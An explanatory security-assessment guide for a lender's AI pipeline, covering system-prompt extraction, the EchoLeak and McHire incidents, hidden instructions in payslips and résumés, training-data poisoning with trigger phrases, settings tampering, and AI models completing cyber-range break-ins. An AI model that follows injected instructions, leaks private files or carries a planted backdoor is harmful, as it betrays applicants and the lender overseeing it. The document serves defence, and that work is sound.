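An outsider can sometimes reach the steps around the lender's models without a stolen key. Every applicant uploads documents that the language model reads, and some lenders run a chat assistant that works from the lender's instructions. The assessor therefore has to find out who, including ordinary users, can read and who can change the prompts, policy pages, cut-offs, applicant records and logs.

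### Why a prompt can't keep a secret

The lender's software places a system prompt, which contains the lender's standing instructions to the model, before each applicant's documents. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. An ordinary computer can block a user without permission from opening a file, but nothing inside a language model reliably separates text it may repeat from text it must keep secret. A line such as "never reveal these instructions" is part of the same sequence, and the model follows it most of the time but not always.

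According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, and found that 92.2 percent were vulnerable to prompt extraction. Anyone can make a custom GPT, so many of those prompts probably had little protection.

Protection helps against known attacks. In one test with synthetic prompts, *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three attacks recovered 80, 65 and 63 percent of unprotected prompts, but none when the researchers added any one of three defences. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) finds that extraction is also harder when prompts are longer and more structured, or when the attacker sees only part of the output. *Just Ask* (2026) nevertheless concludes that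 "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". These findings can all be true, because a defence that stops the tested attacks may fail against others.

The 2025 test also counted an attack as successful only if the recovered text closely matched the whole prompt. That standard is too lax for a lender because it misses partial leaks that would help a forger. For example, a 300-word prompt might tell the model to accept a difference of up to €50 between the payslip and the form. An answer that revealed only the €50 limit would count as a failed attack, even though it would give a forger all the information they need.

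The payslip reader sends its answer to the lender's software, so an applicant never sees that model's words. She could see a model's words in a chat assistant, in a refusal letter that copies the model's reasons, or on a broker's screen. To test these places, the assessor can put a random phrase in the prompt of a test copy and have a colleague try to extract it through each one. A more skilled attacker might succeed even if the colleague fails, so it is safer to write every prompt as if applicants will read it, leaving out credentials, cut-offs and tolerances.

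### How EchoLeak passed private files to a stranger

A leaked prompt is a small loss compared with a leak of the documents a model can fetch. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot might fetch that email along with private files and follow the instructions. It would then put private details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

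The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way, so the "real-world exploit" in the paper's title refers to a demonstration by researchers on a real product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5.

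The attack needed a model that read hostile text, could access private data and could send information out. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping some links and images from external content and reportedly let customers exclude external messages from Copilot in certain contexts. The second measure makes Copilot somewhat less useful, because external messages often contain the answer.

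*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own network monitoring might not detect it. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) list two more disclosure flaws in Copilot, scored 9.3 and 7.1 respectively. Neither is known to have been exploited.

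The lender's payslip reader has to read text from strangers, so the lender must restrict what else it can do. It should see only one applicant's documents and the relevant policy page. The software should accept only a whole number of euros from 0 to 9,999 as the reader's answer. Such a number can carry at most log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text. A model that searched all customers' files and wrote letters to applicants would recreate the conditions for EchoLeak.

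### The applicant records behind McHire

Attackers can also read decision records without going through a model. McHire, a hiring system Paradox.ai built for McDonald's restaurants, uses a chatbot called Olivia to collect applicants' details and give them a personality test. ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire in June 2025. They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed to give only preset replies. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff and entered 123456 as both username and password.

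This opened the account of a test restaurant. The researchers applied for one of its jobs and saw that their application's record number was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another person's record without checking whether the test restaurant was allowed to see it. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. The record included each change in the application's status and a token for logging in as the applicant.

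Paradox.ai gave its own account in *Responsible Security Update* (2025).

| | Researchers' account | Paradox.ai's account |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | Personal data of more than 64 million applicants | One client's chat records, most not tied to a candidate |
| Records opened | No total given | Seven, of which five contained personal data |
| Data exposed | Names, contact details, application history, login tokens | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses |
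| Response | Password disabled in under two hours, full fix confirmed the next evening | Resolved within a few hours |

The figure of 64 million probably comes from the record numbers, which would make it a count of conversations. Someone who applied twice would appear twice, and an abandoned chat might contain no name. The number of people exposed could therefore be much lower, but it can't be estimated from the five records the researchers viewed before stopping, once they had proved the flaw. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's nevertheless cited those five records as a sign of limited effect.

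Paradox.ai also said that nobody else had logged into the test account since 2019. That doesn't rule out access through other accounts, because the researchers say anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the second flaw. To rule that out, the company would have to check whether any account had requested records from outside that account's own restaurant.

Paradox.ai's security certifications would not have warned McDonald's about the old account. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for two well-known security standards, and that its later annual penetration tests missed the account. The company explained that it had not held contractors to its internal standards in 2019. In a separate incident in June 2025, malware stole hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer, though the company says few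 of them still worked.

A lender can test for the McHire flaw in an hour. The assessor creates two invented applicants, signs in as one and requests the other's record, then repeats the test with a broker's account and a junior employee's. The server should refuse each time. The assessor should also try to change the other record, since a server that doesn't check permission for reading may not check it for writing either. Random record numbers make guessing harder, but they don't replace the permission check.

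### What outsiders could do with leaked rules

Details of how two search companies rank results have become public. In January 2023, someone posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from the Russian company Yandex. The files listed some 1,900 ranking factors, the signals that help decide the order of search results, and gave starting weights for some of them. Many factors were marked as out of use. In 2024, internal documentation for Google's search systems became public by accident. It listed more than 14,000 attributes that Google recorded, but not how much weight each had in ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against relying on incomplete or outdated information.

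A website owner can change a page and watch its position, so even a bare list of factors gives them experiments to try. A loan applicant gains less from such a list because she has few easy chances to experiment. Exact limits are more useful to her because she can act on them immediately, for example if she learns that the lender approves scores below 0.08 or overlooks differences of €50.

Leaked rules matter most when they rely on what applicants report about themselves, so the lender should look for those rules first. If a rule accepts any employer's name without checking it, for example, the lender should replace it before it leaks. The lender can change a leaked tolerance in an afternoon, but rebuilding a model around features that applicants can't fake would take much longer.

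### Instructions hidden in submitted documents

Prompt injection, which EchoLeak used to read private files, can also change a decision. The attacker writes an instruction into a document, often in white or tiny letters that a person won't notice, and the model may follow it. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions to give only positive reviews. The instructions were apparently aimed at reviewers who let a language model judge papers for them. The finding did not show that any paper got a better review as a result.

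Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured an effect in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. In each round, they added a sentence to one résumé that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank that candidate first. In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In another, half had ten years and half had five.

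| Model | Candidate who added the text | Added text | Average places gained | Rounds in which the candidate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of ten equals | Praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of ten equals | Command | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | One of ten equals | Praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | One of ten equals | Command | 2.4 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Weaker candidate in mixed group | Command | 6.5 | 93% |
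| GPT-4o-mini | Weaker candidate in mixed group | Command | 2.6 | 46% |

Equal candidates have no correct order, so a slight nudge can move one of them several places. The result for DeepSeek's mixed group is more worrying. If the model normally puts the five stronger candidates first, a weaker one starts in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places moves that candidate almost to the top. Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection works less well on average when candidates differ in quality, but it worked better on DeepSeek when they did.

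Only one candidate can come first, so the advantage faded as more of them added the text. With DeepSeek, it almost vanished once about 80 percent had done so. A lender doesn't get this protection because it compares each score with a fixed cut-off, so every successful manipulation can produce a loan. The experiment covered one job and two models, with no defences and no human reviewer, so its percentages can't be applied to payslips.

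Real applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly hide keywords. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruiting company hireEZ. Their detector flagged hidden text in 2,030, about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of these contained only extra keywords, such as skills, and some dated from 2019, before language models were common in hiring. Based on the study's percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to a model.

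The researchers call 1 percent a conservative lower bound, but the true figure could be lower or higher. In a manual check, 86 percent of the detector's findings were genuine, which would reduce 2,030 to about 1,750. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but with a sample of that size, as many as 3 percent of cleared résumés could still contain some. The study shows that people regularly try hiding text in résumés, but not whether it gets them jobs.

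### What 250 planted documents can do

An attacker could also try data poisoning, which means planting examples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The best-known experimental study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

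The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. Each planted document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger while behaving normally without it.

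Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. If that share were 0.1 percent, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million of its 260 billion training tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the tokens. An attacker could write that many documents in a day or two, so a large training set protects a model much less than people had thought.

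That doesn't show that anyone can steer a lending decision. If the payslip reader produced gibberish, the lender's software would find no number in the answer and pass the application to a person, which would delay it without benefiting the fraudster. To gain anything, he would need the reader to do something less noticeable, such as adding €800 to the pay on any payslip that names a certain firm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and that earlier work found complex behaviours harder to plant. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data at all. Even a successful attack on the payslip reader would not change the scoring model, because that model learned from the lender's own loans.

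The evidence on whether later training removes planted behaviour is mixed, so a lender shouldn't count on such training to clean a model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a different planted behaviour, switching from English to German. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tampering with 90 of 4,500 examples (2 percent) taught a model to drop its refusals after a trigger phrase, and a later round of clean training stopped this. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviour planted at a rate of 0.1 percent survived clean later training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. One of its two ways of writing the planted text worked much better than the other.

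The model that the lender fine-tuned on 20,000 officers' decisions is a more realistic target, because an insider could add examples directly to its training data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned models during fine-tuning, and the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

Outsiders willing to spend money can also influence the lender's training data. Suppose 20 past borrowers worked for a small firm and 6 of them (30 percent) defaulted. A fraud ring takes out 40 small loans, listing that firm as the employer, and repays them all. The firm's default rate falls to 6 out of 60, or 10 percent, and after retraining the model may approve the ring's larger applications. If the lender had merged rare employers into one category, those 40 loans would hardly affect a model trained on 10,000 loans. Before each retraining, the lender should look for groups whose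 default rate has changed suddenly.

A few newer models read example rows alongside each application instead of learning from them in advance. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies attacks on such rows and includes credit data. A lender using such a model should guard the rows as closely as its cut-offs, because a changed row could affect the next decision.

### Changing one number in the settings

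An intruder who can edit the lender's settings needs no knowledge of machine learning. Raising the approval cut-off is the obvious edit, but a change to a feature is easier to miss. The scoring model divides the applicant's seven years in her job by five, which gives a feature of 1.4. If the intruder changes the five to a four, the feature becomes 1.75:

log-odds = −1 + 0.3 − 1.75 = −2.45, which gives a score of 0.079

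The lender now approves her without review, although the model file, the cut-offs and her application are unchanged. The edit also affects other applicants, as raising a cut-off would, so a careful intruder would instead change only her row in the table of computed features.

The same applies to the policy manual, because the search step feeds its pages to the model. Someone who can edit the page on overtime can change how the model counts overtime for every applicant. Companies often let far more people edit a manual than a program. The assessor should list every person and automated account that can write to each setting, feature table and retrieved page. An attacker with write access to something that others load can do a lot of damage, as the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace showed.

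### Changing an outcome without stealing anything

An applicant who wants one favourable decision may need none of this access. Dividing by four instead of five had the same effect on the score as a claim of eight years and nine months in the job, which she can make on the form. She doesn't need to know the cut-off, since she could claim twelve years.

A hidden instruction is useful to the applicant when the lender checks such claims with a model. If a language model compares the start date on the payslip with the one on the form, an instruction in white text on the payslip might cause it to report a match even when the dates differ. That mistake helps her only if it affects the lender's decision. In this example, a false income alone would not get her past the officer, and neither would hiding all her debts.

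Researchers have also tested how easily altered numbers can mislead credit models. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes attacks that use only a model's decisions, with success rates often above 95 percent, including on models that approve credit cards. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a model for peer-to-peer loans identified 75.8 percent of the borrowers who later defaulted when it was given ordinary applications. The share fell to between 60.2 and 65.9 percent when the researchers altered the inputs with three standard methods.

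Real applicants can do less than these results suggest. The three methods normally use a model's gradients, which applicants don't have, and the tests altered numbers without needing payslips or other documents to support them. The results do show that small changes in the right features can be enough to change a decision. Training the model on altered applications raised the share of defaulters it caught among similarly altered applications to 92.7 percent. But among ordinary applications the share fell from 75.8 to 68.8 percent, so the lender would miss more defaulters in everyday use. Checking the start date with the employer is probably a better use of money.

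For a single applicant, copying the model first would take a great deal of effort and tell her little that she couldn't guess.

### Keeping submitted text away from the rules

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its method for marking untrusted text, Spotlighting, is probabilistic. The software puts random markers around a submitted document, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and the prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. This helps the model distinguish instructions from documents, but it can still confuse them. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises organisations to assume that injection will happen and to design systems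 that contain it.

The lender can contain an attack by leaving the language model very little to decide. The model should extract the pay and start date it finds, and ordinary software should compare them with the form. Text in a payslip then can't reach the scoring model or the cut-offs. A hidden instruction could still make the language model output a false figure, but it couldn't directly instruct the software to approve the loan.

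The lender can also look for the hidden text, but general detectors are a poor choice for this. Zhang and colleagues tried three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two missed at least 93 percent of those 100, and the third flagged nearly every résumé. The researchers' own detectors look for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see. One checks the size and colour of the letters and uses a language model only on suspicious passages, which costs $0.0001 per file. The other compares an image of each page with the extracted text and costs $0.0134 per file. For the lender's 400 payslips a day, the first would cost 4 cents and the second $5.36.

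Both detectors would raise some false alarms, because templates and watermarks can also leave invisible text. The lender should therefore send a flagged payslip to an officer instead of automatically refusing the applicant. Neither detector helps against an ordinary forgery that states a false salary in visible text.

### Signed settings and replayed cases

The lender can keep its cut-offs, feature definitions and prompts in a file with a version number and a digital signature. The signature is a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file, and the scoring software won't load a file with a wrong signature. A second employee approves each new version, and the log records which version produced each decision. This would stop the intruder who changed the five to a four, provided the signing key isn't on the same server. It wouldn't stop two employees working together, or an intruder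 who replaced the software that checks the signature.

To catch those cases, the lender can have a separate system replay 500 stored applications through the live steps every night and compare the features, scores and outcomes with the originals. The scoring model should give identical results unless someone has approved a new version. The language model's wording may vary slightly, so for that step the lender should compare only the extracted figures.

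The formula for the chance of a leak among several holders also gives the chance that a replay finds a change. If the change affects 1 percent of applications, replaying 500 random cases has a 99 percent chance of finding it. If it affects 0.1 percent, the chance is 39 percent. The lender can improve these odds by adding invented applicants who score just above and below each cut-off, where small changes show first. A replay won't reveal a false payslip, because the original decision and the replay would both use the same false figures. It also won't reveal an edit to one person's record. To detect that, the lender needs a log that the scoring server can add to but not alter, and someone who compares a sample of logged figures with the original documents.

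### What a loan officer can catch

A successful manipulation moves an application below the approval cut-off, where it is approved automatically without an officer's review. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near decision thresholds. This would help with clumsy attempts, but the lender should also review a random sample of automatic approvals.

If officers check 5 percent of those approvals, the chance that they see at least one of a ring's forty applications is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. If they recognise only half of the forgeries, the chance of catching the ring falls to 64 percent. They might discover the first forgery after the ring has received most of its money, so they should be able to stop payments on similar applications while the lender investigates.

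The officer's screen should also show the original payslip beside the text extracted from it. An officer who sees only the model's summary, "pay matches form", has no reason to doubt it. The payslip would reveal a wrong figure, and the extracted text would reveal hidden white text that is invisible on the page. An officer with several hundred files a day will probably start agreeing with the score. The lender can measure this by adding a few invented applications with obvious errors to the queue each week and counting how many the officers approve.

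## Ranking the routes and choosing what to fix first

The tests give the lender dozens of findings but no order in which to fix them. To rank them, the assessor needs to know who could use each route, how much it would cost them and whom it would harm. Nobody has measured how often such attacks succeed against lenders. The closest substitute is a pair of RAND reports in which experts judged how feasible various attacks are against AI developers.

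### RAND's attacker classes and scores

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights, and defines five classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Hacker looking for easy targets |
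| 3 | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal group or insider |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State-backed group |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Leading state, on a top priority |

Insiders have far less money than criminal groups, but RAND puts both in class 3 because defending against them takes a similar investment. A dishonest loan applicant belongs in class 1, a fraud ring in class 2 or 3, and the lender's own engineer in class 3.

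RAND then scored each vector for each class. A score of 1 means one operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent.

| Attack | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a software flaw that already has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
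| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending access after a first break-in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Going through a vendor with access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extracting the model through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ordinary attacks score highest, and a lender can probably rely on that pattern. It should ignore the bottom row, because that row concerns models with billions of weights. An attacker can recover all four numbers in a four-number scoring model with four queries.

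### What the scores measure

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the results as a "center of mass" of expert opinion. A score of 4 for bribery is an estimate that about 70% of attempts would work, not a success rate measured from real attempts.

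RAND's definitions also limit what a lender can conclude from the scores. RAND assumed a victim with only basic defences, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if he never got them. Each score applies to a single operation. If ten amateurs each had an independent 10 percent chance, which RAND would score as 1, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. A well-known platform attracts many more attempts than a small lender does.

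RAND covered only theft. It left out data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't run code, so its scores don't help judge how easily someone could change a loan decision.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the list to 44 vectors for their 2026 report on know-how. The six additions include former employees and elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in friendly conversation). Ten experts attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. They gave yes-or-no judgments of feasibility, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score mainly means that most experts thought an attack feasible, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 probability bands.

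The experts thought that even class 1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees and staff who fall for tricks. They thought the same of attacks through tampered software components, such as a malicious package that developers download by mistake. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs a score of only 1 for attacks through code that the target builds into its own software. Such attacks may have become easier, but the two assessments also used different experts, scales and targets, which could explain the change.

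### Choosing a security level

Both reports define five security levels, numbered to match the attacker classes. For example, a company at level 2 should be able to stop most class 2 attackers. For model weights, RAND's level 1 includes familiar measures such as regular software updates, access logs and a login factor besides the password. For know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add exit procedures for staff at level 2 and a ban on personal devices at level 3, and staff may have to live on site by level 5.

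A small lender should aim for level 2 throughout, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to add little burden. It also needs some level 3 measures for the few people who can change cut-offs or open past loan records, because those people are insiders. Levels 4 and 5 would cost more than the lender's models are worth. The measures within each level of the 2026 report are unranked by design, so the lender still has to decide what to do first.

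### What the incident record leaves out

The first problem with counting real incidents instead of asking experts is that the record underrepresents the most skilled attackers. RAND notes that most operations by highly capable attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and that many of its national-security interviewees said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that, on average, 6.9 years pass between an attacker discovering a software flaw and somebody else publicly disclosing it.

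Disclosure rules distort the public record further. Uber reported its breach to state attorneys general because it involved driving licences. If a thief copied only the lender's four-number scoring model, the lender would have no duty under data-protection law to tell anyone. The public record therefore makes theft of personal data look more common, relative to theft of models, than it is.

Early counts and notices often understate the damage, as they did for Uber and Fireworks, so an assessor who uses a recent incident should check it again after a few months.

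Researchers' findings should be listed separately from crimes. EchoLeak and the McHire login were serious flaws in real products, but neither finding showed that criminals had exploited them. The July intrusion at Hugging Face fits neither group because OpenAI's test agents carried it out.

Finally, nobody has published a count of the platforms that attackers tried and failed to enter. If criminals had tried 30 platforms to get into the 15 that Wiz counted, their success rate would be 50 percent, and if they had tried 1,500, it would be 1 percent. Incidents can show that a route works and how far an intruder got, but the lender can't use them to work out the yearly chance it would need to rank the routes precisely.

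### Whether AI-run attacks change the order

The 2024 scores may also be out of date, because in tests AI models can now carry out a whole break-in by themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step.

| Published in 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
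| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The April result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives the May figures.

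Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. At $168, an attack on a hardened network costs about a sixth of the budget that RAND allows a hobbyist. RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill requires people and money, which is becoming less true.

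A range is still easier to attack than a well-defended platform. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no staff to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A fault in the range's router also let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud login services or real users. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

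Other evidence suggests the range results could understate the danger. AISI calls them a minimum, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, thinks many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

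Attackers don't usually have these models with the safeguards off, but they can download open-weight models and remove any safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither finished it. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large gains that closed models made from April. If the lag holds, the lender has about half a year to prepare after each such gain.

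Criminals and states are already using AI in real attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. AI agents did roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work.

By making attacks of this kind easier, AI increases the lender's risk from unpatched servers, hosting platforms and suppliers, where an intruder has to find several weaknesses and connect them. It makes much less difference to routes that never needed skill, such as using an exposed key or claiming a false start date. The supplier route was already near the top of the lender's list, and AI strengthens the case for putting it first. Theft of model files from the platform also becomes more likely, but the lender loses less from it, so it stays below the routes that affect people's data or loan decisions.

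### The lender's ranking

The lender's inventory has seven kinds of item: applicants' documents and logs, past loan records, the scoring model, the fine-tuned model, prompts and policy pages, rules and settings, and credentials. An attacker could try to reach each one by five routes: queries, submitted documents, the platform, a supplier or stolen credential, or an insider. For each of the 35 pairs of item and route, the assessor should ask whether the attacker could read the item and whether he could alter it.

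Most pairs of route and item take about a minute to check. For example, an attacker can't use a payslip to reach the scoring model's file if the program that opens payslips has no access to that file. Where two routes lead to the same item, the one that takes an attacker less effort usually sets the priority. The table groups the remaining pairs.

| Rank | Target and route | Attacker class | Attacker's cost | Evidence | Harm |
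|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payslips, loan records and logs, through a supplier or stolen credential | 2–3 | One break-in, often spread over many victims | Strong | Thousands of people lose control of their financial details |
| 2 | A loan decision, through a false claim or hidden text | 1 | A forged payslip | Moderate | €8,000 a loan, or €320,000 for a ring of forty |
| 3 | Cut-offs, features and policy pages, through an insider or stolen staff login | 2–3 | Almost nothing for an insider | Weak | Wrong decisions until someone notices |
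| 4 | Key to the language model, through a hosting service | 2–3 | One break-in, often spread over many victims | Strong | Up to €20 a day with a cap, perhaps tens of thousands without |
| 5 | Model files, through the platform | 3 | High but falling | Moderate | Fraudsters can test applications in private |
| 6 | Customer details memorised by the fine-tuned model, through free-text questions | 1–3 | Time and a suitable login | Weak | Details of a few borrowers |
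| 7 | Scoring model, by copying it through the loan form | 3 | About €41,000 | Weak | The same as for a stolen file |
| 8 | System prompt, through a chat assistant | 1 | A few hours | Moderate | Little, if it contains no secrets |
| 9 | A borrower's presence in the training data, through scores | 3 | Must already have the record | Weak | Small for an ordinary loan |

Evidence is "strong" if criminals have carried out the attack on a comparable company. It is "moderate" if researchers have carried it out on real products, or if people have tried something similar elsewhere. It is "weak" if it comes from tests on public data or from reasoning alone. Weak evidence should not by itself lower a rank, but it is a reason to run a cheap test before buying an expensive defence.

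The supplier route ranks first, narrowly ahead of false claims, because its harm falls on applicants, who did not choose the suppliers and can't take their bank statements back. A lender that counted only its own losses would probably put false claims first, because they happen more often.

Third place is the most debatable. No attacker is publicly known to have changed a lender's cut-offs, and an assessor could reasonably rank this route lower. But an insider needs no special tools for it, and the changed cut-offs could affect every application for weeks.

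The laboratory's own weights are not in the table. Losing them would be a disaster for the laboratory but would hardly affect the lender.

### How the suppliers add up

Suppose three suppliers hold payslips: the laboratory, the firm that tests the prompt and the backup service. With the same invented 2 percent yearly chance for each, the earlier formula for independent holders gives

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent

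The chance that all three have a breach in the same year is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000.

But suppliers that share a cloud provider are not independent. Suppose half of each supplier's 2 percent chance of a breach comes from a failure at that provider that would expose all three. The chance of at least one breach then falls to about 4 percent, because a single failure now accounts for several breaches. But the chance that all three have a breach rises to about 1 percent, 1,250 times the earlier figure. A lender that assumed the suppliers were independent would overestimate the chance of having any breach and greatly underestimate the chance of having all three.

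Suppliers can also expose one another. If the testing firm stores a key to the backup service, a thief who breaks into the testing firm can get into both. Criminals may attack many companies of the same kind within weeks, as they did in October 2026. The assessor should therefore ask which cloud provider each supplier uses and whether any supplier has another's key. If two suppliers depend on the same company, the lender should plan for losing everything the two hold.

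If the yearly chance were 5 percent instead of 2, the calculation that assumes independence would give 14.3 percent, so uncertainty about the individual chance matters at least as much as the choice of formula.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The ranking depends on what the lender owns and who wants it. The next table covers five of the routes, with one fact changed in each column.

| Route | Lender as described | Open interface with exact scores | Frontier-scale model | State attacker |
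|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data through a supplier | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| False claim or hidden text | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Settings through an insider | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Model files through the platform | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With an open interface, copying the scoring model costs cents instead of €41,000. A fraud ring could also test its fake applicants directly on the interface. An outsider then has no reason to steal the file, so that route drops to last place.

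If the lender owned a frontier-scale model (one as capable as the best available), the model file would be worth far more than the lender's loans. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Few attackers could extract all the weights of such a model through queries, but rivals could distil it, so copying would rank second. A speed limit on outgoing traffic would then be one of the first defences to buy, although it does almost nothing to protect a 4-megabyte file.

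A state might want to know which officials are in debt or to disrupt lending, and it could place or recruit an insider to do either. It would have little interest in an €8,000 loan. RAND gives class 4 attackers a score of 5 for going through services and equipment that the target uses. It also points out that a state can reuse tools it has already paid for, so a state might use an attack on a small target even if the attack was expensive to develop. The lender can't realistically keep such an attacker out, so its best protection is to hold less data.

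### Legal duties that affect the choice

European law removes some of these choices. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the lender and its suppliers to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the cost and the available technology. The risk it refers to is the risk to people, and this supports protecting applicants' data first. The article also lists regular testing among the measures to consider, so the lender should be able to show how it checks each defence.

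Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the lender must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised alteration, so this duty can apply when an intruder changes an applicant's income from €2,400 to €4,200, even if no data is copied.

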